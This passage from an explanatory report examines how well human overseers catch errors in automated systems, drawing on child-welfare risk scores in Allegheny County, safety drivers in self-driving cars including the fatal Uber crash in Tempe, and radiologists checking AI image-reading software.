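Workers can depart from a score without having spotted anything wrong with it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they treated such scores. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they seldom changed it to match, and they justified it by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked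 context. If Allegheny's workers did the same, a misleading 13 did little harm because they gave little weight to mid-range scores.

### Whether experience helped

Many of the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, which could explain their results. If so, future results may be worse, because every new recruit learns the job with a score on the screen. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this question but could not answer it.

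Cheng and Chouldechova tested it by dividing 76 workers into three groups. The 11 senior workers had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it. The 16 junior workers had started after the launch and handled at least 300. They classed the other 49 as temporary. All three groups saw similar scores and similar proportions of wrong scores.

The main comparison used 12,981 unflagged referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Workers were more likely to investigate a referral when its score was too low than when a referral correctly had that score. The increase was 13.8 percentage points for senior workers, 14.8 for junior workers and 14.0 for temporary workers. The differences between these groups are well within the range of chance. The researchers also found no conclusive difference among 1,494 flagged referrals, which workers could screen out only with a supervisor's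 approval.

This weakens the idea that workers needed practice without the tool. Such practice may still be useful, because the junior workers might have learned how to read a file from the senior colleagues around them. An office staffed entirely by people trained with the tool could do worse. Junior workers already relied on the score slightly more than senior workers did. Among workers with the same kinds of referral, each extra point was associated with a 1.1 percentage point increase in a junior worker's chance of investigating, compared with 0.8 for a senior worker. Senior workers also investigated more often at every score, though supervisors may have given them the harder cases.

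A lack of feedback may explain why experience made so little difference. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, call workers did not learn what happened to families after making their recommendation. Even a worker who had screened thousands of calls would therefore have had few chances to learn from mistakes.

### Whether the decisions were right

The studies compare the score workers saw with the score the tool should have given. The correct score is itself only a prediction, so a worker who sees a faulty 13 and acts as if it were the correct 19 may still be wrong about the child.

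When a worker screens out a referral, no investigator visits, and the county may never learn whether the child was safe. An investigation, when there is one, provides some evidence. The 2020 study found that, among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low led to services, compared with 15% of the others. In the later regression, investigations of families whose scores were too low were also much more likely to lead to services or the reopening of an earlier case. Workers were therefore picking out families that their colleagues also judged to need help. But a family's history can influence investigators too, so their agreement is not fully independent, and it provides no evidence about the families that nobody visited.

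For these reasons, the catch rate and the false override rate can't be calculated. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in 77% of the referrals that should have carried a flag, with little difference between those that did and those that did not. The catch rate would be about 77% if every missing flag counted as an error and every investigation of a referral with a missing flag counted as a catch. But workers had screened in 65% of comparable referrals before the tool was introduced, so they would probably have investigated most of these referrals without seeing a score. Some of the remaining 23% may also have been sensible decisions not to investigate.

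The county investigates about as many referrals as it has staff for, so as the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% among referrals that qualified for a flag, it fell from 61% to 49% among those that did not. An unnecessary investigation puts a family through a home visit and can take up time that another child needed.

The evidence on whether the tool improved decisions overall is mixed. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) presents an independent evaluation that used statistical comparisons over time, not a randomised trial. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* quotes the evaluation as finding that the tool raised accuracy for children whom workers screened in and may have slightly lowered it for those they screened out. The county published the evaluation in April 2019, two months after the fault ended, so nearly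 all the data it could use came from the period with faulty scores.

Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion, finding in data from 2010 to 2020 that both missed cases and needless investigations became less common after the launch. They treat later removal from the home as the sign that a child had needed an investigation. This measure has the advantage of covering families that were screened out, but removal depends partly on the agency's own decisions, and a family under investigation has more chances to lose a child than one that nobody visits. Two of the three researchers also belonged to the team that won the contract to develop the tool.

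### Race and poverty

The 2022 study also examined whether the tool, or the workers' departures from it, widened gaps between groups. It compared the share of referrals that workers screened in before and after the launch with the share that the tool alone would have selected by taking the highest-scoring referrals, up to the same number of investigations.

| Referrals | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
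|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black children | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points before and after the launch, and would have been 15 if the tool had decided alone. The gap between poorer neighbourhoods (those where at least a fifth of households are below the poverty line) and other neighbourhoods fell from 5 points to 1, though the regression showed no clear effect of the tool on it. With the tool alone, it would have been 11. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers treated the score differently depending on the child's race. The gaps were smaller than they would have been with the tool alone because workers also used other information.

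The racial comparison uses the faulty scores the tool displayed, so it does not show how a working version would have performed. Cheng and Chouldechova found that white children's scores were more likely to be too high and Black children's more likely to be too low. With correct scores, the tool alone would probably have produced an even wider racial gap. The county never intended to let the tool decide alone.

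Errors in the scores also appear to explain most of an apparent racial bias in the workers' decisions. When the scores shown were the same, workers screened in referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for whether the score was too high or too low, the difference fell to 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. It would therefore have been a mistake to address the disparity by making workers follow the scores more closely.

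Rittenhouse and colleagues, by contrast, find that the tool narrowed the racial gap by 3.3 percentage points. Before the launch, workers screened in referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. Their data run for much longer and include a period after the fault had ended. They also compare Black children with white children, whereas Fogliato and colleagues compare referrals involving a Black child with all others. These differences may explain the disagreement. A narrower gap does not by itself show that workers made fewer mistakes, since an agency could narrow the gap by overlooking more children in danger in one group or needlessly investigating more families in the other.

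### Who found the fault

The researchers praise the county for discovering and disclosing the fault. The fix came on 1 February 2019, 30 months after the tool's launch. By then the county had replaced the first version of the tool with a second, in December 2018, according to Allegheny County's *Developing predictive risk models support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2019).

None of the three studies of the fault reports that workers' overrides exposed it, and Cheng and Chouldechova write that workers were unaware of the problem. Workers disagreed with the tool too often for an override to draw attention to a fault. They screened out about a third of flagged referrals and screened in around 30% of those with the lowest scores. The county also expected them to use their own judgment, so an override could mean that the score was wrong, that the caller had said something important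 or that a sibling was already receiving help. A worker could make the right decision for one family without anyone learning that the database queries were broken.

Counting the tool's flags might have exposed the fault sooner. In the 2022 data, the tool should have flagged 26% of referrals but flagged only 8.5%. The developers could have estimated how many flags to expect from years of old referrals, so a shortfall of two-thirds should have stood out. Storing the inputs behind each live score and comparing a sample with the families' records would have been a more direct test, and neither check relies on call workers to notice a problem.

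After the fix, decisions followed the score more closely. In Cheng and Chouldechova's figures for Black and white children, each extra point was associated with a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of an investigation, compared with 0.6 while the fault lasted. Workers may have trusted the score more once it matched the files, or the score may have become a better summary of what they could already see. The change of version makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

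The tool remains in use. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a score that now estimates the likelihood that a child will be harmed within two years. Staff still combine it with their own judgment to decide whether to investigate, offer services or take a less intrusive step.

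## Safety drivers in automated cars

A safety driver sits in an automated car to take over when it makes a mistake. Allegheny's call workers could keep a family's file open until they had made up their minds, but a safety driver has to judge the car's steering and braking as they happen. At 45 miles per hour, the car travels 66 feet for every second the driver takes to decide.

The safety driver has to watch a system that is usually right, recognise a wrong manoeuvre and take the controls within a few seconds. Errors are hard to recognise because the driver often needs to act before the car has done anything wrong. If a pedestrian steps into the road 250 feet ahead, a car that is about to brake and a car that has failed to detect her look the same from the driver's seat. Waiting to see whether the car brakes leaves less distance to stop. But a driver who brakes at once never learns whether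 the car would have stopped, so it is difficult to tell whether the intervention was necessary.

### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

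| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the label between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Placed an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round it | Looking down |
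| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off as the driver took over | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had worked, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, often a stationary one. Uber also had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

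Uber had also limited the car's emergency braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, the software waited for one second, during which it could recheck the hazard or the driver could take over. It did not warn the driver that this wait had begun. If braking within the limit still could not prevent the collision, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact.

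The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

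These choices reduced false alarms by leaving emergencies to the driver. That was reasonable only if drivers caught nearly all emergencies, and Uber had done little to find out whether they did.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during her previous lap. Yet she had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time.

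Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people. Without a second person, nobody else in the car could notice what the driver missed, and the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Being alone probably also made it much easier for a driver to watch television unnoticed.

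Uber could have discovered the problem from its own video of its drivers. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors seldom looked at the video unless somebody had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage. If she behaved on other trips as she did on this one, checking a few randomly chosen minutes would probably have exposed her.

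The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a failure to guard against complacency, and Arizona for insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits the driver's case, because she had broken a clear and reasonable rule. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed most of the safeguards that might have compensated.

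When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that sounded an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also made the car less dependent on the driver by keeping Volvo's emergency braking on and removing the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

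### Why people are poor at watching automation

Thirty-five years before the crash, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this kind of job tends to go wrong. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator. Her first irony, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates it, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. The operator is no longer needed for the easy cases, only for those the designers had no solution for.

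Uber knew that jaywalkers were a hazard and relied on its safety drivers to handle them. The software had no category for a person crossing in the middle of a block, but drivers met such people routinely, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them.

Bainbridge also argued that automation makes the operator worse at the remaining work. Manual skills decline without practice, but taking over may require more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a detailed picture of its current state and needs time to build one. In Tempe, the lack of this picture mattered more than any loss of skill. The driver knew how to brake, but when she looked up she had about a second to understand what was in front of her. In a much later retrospective, *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch describes the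 problems as "still unresolved after all these years".

Even a driver who obeys the rules will miss things, because attention declines during a monitoring task. Researchers have studied this decline, called the vigilance decrement, since the psychologist Norman Mackworth's work on radar operators in the 1940s. Most of it happens in the first 15 minutes of a task, according to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving.

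Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether drivers of automated cars become less vigilant over time. They asked 22 young adults to watch for hazards that the car could not detect during a 40-minute simulated drive. Participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning (*Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?*, 2018), and they reacted more slowly as the drive went on.

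The researchers repeated the experiment with 60 licensed drivers, most of them students, and varied the difficulty. The simulated car drove itself through fog at 60 miles per hour and passed a stopped car at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 19 of the stopped cars stuck out into the lane. Participants, who had handed over their phones and watches, had roughly a third of a second to see each car and had to press a button if it was dangerous.

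Rice University (2019) reported that participants caught, at best, close to 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes, and that accuracy then fell by between 7% and 21% over the drive. The clearest drop came between the first and second ten-minute periods. This early decline is a problem for a policy based on rest breaks. Before the Tempe crash, Uber required a break after 4.5 hours of driving, more than four hours after most of the decline would have occurred.

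False alarms fell during the drive as well. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a growing reluctance to press the button.

These figures should not be applied directly to real safety drivers. The simulator produced a hazard every 38 or 75 seconds, whereas a test driver may wait for hours, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. But a third of a second is an unusually short time to spot a hazard, and an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg for several seconds. Not all studies find a large effect, either. According to Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, studies nearly universally find that supervisors react more slowly the longer the automation has been driving. But in *Mind the road*, a 2025 simulator study, time alone had no significant effect on reactions to hazards, though reactions slowed slightly over time under automation and stayed fairly stable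 in manual driving.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the decline, and the remedy depends on the cause. In the experiment with 60 drivers, people did better when they had fewer cars to inspect and when they knew which side the next one would be on. The researchers concluded that constant watching overloads attention. If so, a company should take other duties away from the driver, and Uber did the opposite when it merged the two jobs. *Underload on the Road* instead associates the decline with tasks that demand too little. On that view, drivers need more to do, as long as it keeps their eyes on the road.

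### Deciding when the driver can leave

California lets companies remove the safety driver in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deploying cars to the public. A company that wants to charge for driverless rides also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Arizona had no comparable safety review when Uber was testing there. The NTSB recommended that the state introduce one and make each applicant explain how it would deal with inattentive drivers.

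For years, the best-known public evidence on test cars was California's annual count of disengagements, times when the software stops driving or the safety driver takes over. In many of these the driver decided to take over, so the count leaves out errors the driver missed and includes unnecessary takeovers.

Suppose two cars each make 20 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. In the first, an alert driver catches 19 of them and also takes over 40 times without good reason, which gives 59 disengagements. In the second, a bored driver catches 8 and takes over needlessly 4 times, which gives 12. Judged by disengagements, the second car looks about five times better, although the software is equally bad and the bored driver let 12 dangerous mistakes through.

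The Tempe trip shows how little a raw count of disengagements can convey. The trip included two. The software alerted the driver to the first about 19 minutes before the crash, and she took over normally. The second came when she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Companies also differ in the roads they use and in when they tell drivers to step in. Uber expected its drivers to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, which would have kept its count of takeovers down. Takeover counts are more useful for comparing one company's results over time, if its routes and instructions stay the same and it separates dangerous events from minor ones. Uber separated them by having drivers mark each takeover on a tablet as "Critical" or "Autonomy". A fall in critical takeovers would then be some evidence of better software. It could also mean that drivers had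 stopped paying attention as the car improved, so the company would also need to check where they were looking.

Crashes are a better measure of harm, but deaths are too rare for test driving to reveal much about them. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, 0.2% of the distance required.

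Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, objected that the fleet need not be so small. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but putting that many cars on the road would be a deployment rather than a test. If the cars were exactly as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die over that distance.

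Test miles have two further limitations. The software changes during the years of driving, so early miles are evidence about a version that no longer exists. And if a safety driver is present, the crash record reflects the combined performance of the car and the driver. It includes only the crashes the driver didn't prevent, but the company needs to know what will happen when no one is checking the car.

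### How Waymo and Tesla removed their drivers

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened rides without a safety driver to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. According to Waymo's own analysis, by September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That distance is less than half the minimum Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so a difference of that size is hard to attribute to chance.

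Tesla moved faster, launching its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). In January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no monitor in the car. Tesla also had evidence from customers who had driven very long distances while supervising a related system in their own cars. But those customers were also checking the system, so their crash record had the same limitation as a test car's.

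Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that, even with safety monitors on board, Tesla reported nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs puts the human rate at one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or about one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes. Because nine crashes is a small sample, Tesla's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 29,000 miles to one every 120,000.

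The comparison is still rough. Tesla's reports include minor contacts that a human driver might never report, and they do not establish who was at fault. On the other hand, these nine crashes happened despite the monitors, who usually sat in the passenger seat without a steering wheel or pedals. Crash reports also omit the number of crashes the monitors prevented, which would be a better guide to the risk of removing them.

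Later evidence is also unfavourable but weak. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that robotaxi crashes have been growing faster than miles driven. The cars may be doing worse without monitors, or Tesla may be sending them to more difficult places.

In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it was evaluating the rollout. If an ordinary robotaxi turns out to be less safe than expected, the company can put a safety driver back in it the next day, but a safety driver in a Cybercab would have no way to steer.

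When Jacobs was writing, Tesla's cars still needed human drivers in California because the state had not authorised the company to operate without them. Tesla could therefore remove the drivers in one state but had to keep them in another, although the software differed little.

### What remains after the driver has gone

People still check driverless cars from a distance. At most companies, remote staff advise the software but don't drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. If roadworks block a street, for example, the car can stop and ask a person which way to go. This escalation makes the person's task more like reviewing a file, because a stopped car can wait for an answer.

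Remote assistance is little use in an emergency like the one in Tempe. The software did not predict the collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have left a remote worker almost no time to receive a video feed, understand it and respond. Before that, the software had wrongly predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's way, so nothing would have triggered a request for help. A company that removes the driver therefore needs a car that can handle every fast emergency by itself.

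Tesla also lets remote staff drive its cars, and they can make errors of their own. In July 2025, a monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a temporary barricade at about 9 miles per hour. Neither car had passengers. Tesla later filed four more crash reports, including one categorised as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Outsiders cannot calculate a false override rate from these crashes because they don't know how often remote staff take over without incident.

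Companies can also monitor the whole fleet for patterns that no individual driver would notice. After Uber removed its one-second braking delay, it looked for an increase in hard braking caused by false alarms and found none at speeds up to 25 miles per hour. Similar monitoring might have exposed the fault in Allegheny's system.

Some faults are discovered only after an accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver who had seen the collision would probably have kept the car stopped. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled its fleet to change the software.

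When a review of automated cars' past driving finds a fault, the company can often correct it in every car within days, through a recall that is just a software update. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

Such review depends on accurate reports of who or what was in control. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its crash reports as confidential business information. Until the fuller versions appeared in 2026, readers could easily have attributed the crashes involving the fence and the barricade to the software.

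## Radiologists checking image-reading software

A radiologist checks software against a still image and can look for as long as the day's workload allows, whereas a safety driver has only a few seconds to judge a moving car. The software may mark suspicious spots on a mammogram, score how likely a scan is to show disease, or draft a report that a chest X-ray is normal. Radiologists have trained for years to do the same work, so one might expect them to catch most of the software's mistakes. Researchers can test this directly, because in a reading room they can safely and deliberately give radiologists wrong outputs and count how many they correct.

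### What silent trials reveal

The model in the Toronto kidney trial flagged all 523 kidneys, but no child had an extra test or an operation as a result, because Kwong and colleagues had hidden its predictions from the doctors. If the model had gone straight into the clinic, surgeons would probably have noticed the fault quickly. But a hospital that looked only for missed cases would have found no errors, because a model that flags every kidney never misses an obstructed one.

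The silent trials also showed roughly how much checking the repaired model would need. The team had set the threshold to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys because it considered missed ones especially harmful. After retraining, the model caught 97% of the 75 obstructed kidneys in a second silent trial and correctly cleared 54% of the 636 others. That makes about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones, so surgeons would have had to dismiss four of every five flags, a burden that the AUROC of 0.91 does not reflect.

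The share of patients who are seriously ill can also differ between live use and the test set. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes models that ran silently on chest X-rays in a hospital for about a month from 22 May 2020. Of 375 X-rays, 10.1% came from patients who deteriorated within 96 hours, compared with 20.3% in the test set. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who deteriorate and correctly clears 80% of the rest. This difference alone would cut the share of its warnings that are correct from about a half to under a third, so doctors would have to dismiss more false alarms for each correct warning than the test results suggested.

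A silent trial can be easier to approve than a live one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS trial of software that prioritises chest X-rays. The trial hid the software's outputs, so patients' care did not change and hospital managers could approve it as a service evaluation. The team then used the results to configure the software and write its safety case.

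Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. These error rates were hard for doctors to notice because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

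### When the software is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

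| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is the catch rate. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. The middle column implies that readers also overrode 18% to 20% of the correct suggestions (the false override rate). The supposed software was wrong in 30% of the 40 cases. At these rates, the residual error would be about 38% for the inexperienced group, 36% for the moderately experienced and 29% for the very experienced. Only the very experienced readers would have improved on the software, and only slightly.

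That comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists. The ratings form a scale, and a rating that is off by one step may make no difference to the patient. The experiment also had no condition without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the readers would have got wrong unaided. Sánchez points out that nobody's treatment depended on the answers and that real systems make far fewer mistakes. The catch rates are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but they are a poor estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

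People may not defer to machines more than they defer to each other. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Experience seems to help most when the software flags a problem that isn't there, because an expert can look at the marked spot and decide that it is harmless. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Of the scans where the AI marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each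 group had only three readers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

When the software misses a cancer, the error is harder to correct because there is no mark to look at. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity on these cancers was 71% without AI, or about ten of the 14, and 39% with it, or five or six.

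In another 14 cases, the AI had marked something although the woman did not have cancer. The readers' median specificity, the share of these cases they correctly judged to be clear, rose from 21% to 39%. They may have become more reluctant to call women back for further tests, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. But eye-tracking gives some support to the idea that the missing marks affected the readers. When the AI missed a cancer, they fixed their gaze on fewer points per second than they had without the AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47.

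The readers had little experience with AI, which may have made them more or less cautious than regular users. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser argues that radiologists accustomed to good software might overlook a change in its performance after an update. Clauser also argues that each hospital should regularly test its software on a separate set of local images.

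A wrong AI estimate can also change how radiologists manage a patient even when they read the image correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes gave a breast image the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A hospital that compared only the BI-RADS categories would count these cases as successful corrections.

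### Whether anything makes readers more careful

RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. There is little evidence for these measures, though they all sound sensible.

A warning that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough by itself. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, a much stronger warning than a label on a screen. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases, and that half reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that physicians who had taken the course could still be misled, but it had no untrained group for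 comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

Displaying the software's confidence could help a reader decide which marks to doubt, but it would help less with missed cancers. The software in the NHS experiment marked only regions that scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion, so a cancer that scored 5 would have no mark for the hospital to label with a probability. Sánchez warns that explanations produced after a prediction also have limits, because they can increase trust without helping doctors tell right outputs from wrong ones.

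Reading the image first looks more promising. Working alone, the NHS readers found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. They would probably have kept most of that advantage if they had recorded a verdict before seeing the AI's marks and could not withdraw a suspicion merely because the AI had no mark there. But they would also have kept their false alarms, and the hospital would have saved less time. This is an inference from one small experiment. Sánchez also favours forming a view before consulting the software, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis.

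Making radiologists distrust the software would lead them to override more of its correct outputs, so that is not a solution either. Some already have reason to be wary. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* reports that, according to a senior radiologist, many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software.

### When errors become rare

The experiments above contain far more errors than a radiologist would meet at work, and rare errors are easier to miss, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of baggage screening in which researchers reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. The share of targets that people missed rose fourfold. This may be partly because people get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Trained radiologists and airport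 security officers show the effect too.

If the miss rate started at 10%, the results for 1,000 bags would look like this:

| | Targets in 50% of bags | Targets in 1% of bags |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 500 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Targets found | 450 | 6 |
| Targets missed | 50 | 4 |

Far fewer targets get through in the second case, even though the screener performs worse. But the screener now finds six targets in 1,000 bags, compared with 450 before.

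A radiologist who checks software is looking for its errors, which can be much rarer than the disease. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened are likely to have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. If the number is four and the software marks 90% of the cancers, one mammogram in 2,500 contains an unmarked cancer. If an update raises the 90% to 95%, the rate falls to one in 5,000.

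Suppose that a radiologist finds 60% of the unmarked cancers before the update. In 100,000 mammograms, the old software leaves 40 cancers unmarked and the radiologist misses 16 of them. The new software leaves 20 unmarked. How many cancers the two then miss together depends on what happens to the radiologist's catch rate:

| Catch rate after the update | Cancers missed by both |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8 |
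| 40% | 12 |
| 30% | 14 |
| 20% | 16 |

The improvement disappears if the radiologist's miss rate doubles while the software's halves. That would be an unusually strong prevalence effect. In the baggage experiment, the miss rate rose only fourfold when targets became 50 times rarer, though participants had no software to help them. Better software will therefore usually reduce missed cancers, but by less than a test of the software alone would suggest. Since a lower catch rate also raises the break-even point, a check that was worthwhile with the old software may not be worthwhile with the new one.

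### Planting cases

One remedy is to plant errors so that radiologists encounter them more often. A hospital could add old mammograms showing known cancers to the day's work, remove the software's marks from some of them, and tell the radiologist afterwards which ones were planted.

The evidence that planted cases improve detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the prevalence effect in the laboratory, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms. In breast screening, a false alarm can bring a healthy woman back for more tests. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, sensitivity with planted cases was no better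 than with double screening, in which two people examine each case.

Planted cases are still useful for measuring the catch rate. Airport screeners needed about 100 planted images each for a reliable comparison between groups. Adding 100 planted cancers to the 5,000 mammograms a radiologist might read in a year would increase the reading by 2%, but the radiologist would then see about five planted cancers for every real one, so the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

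### Reducing two radiologists to one

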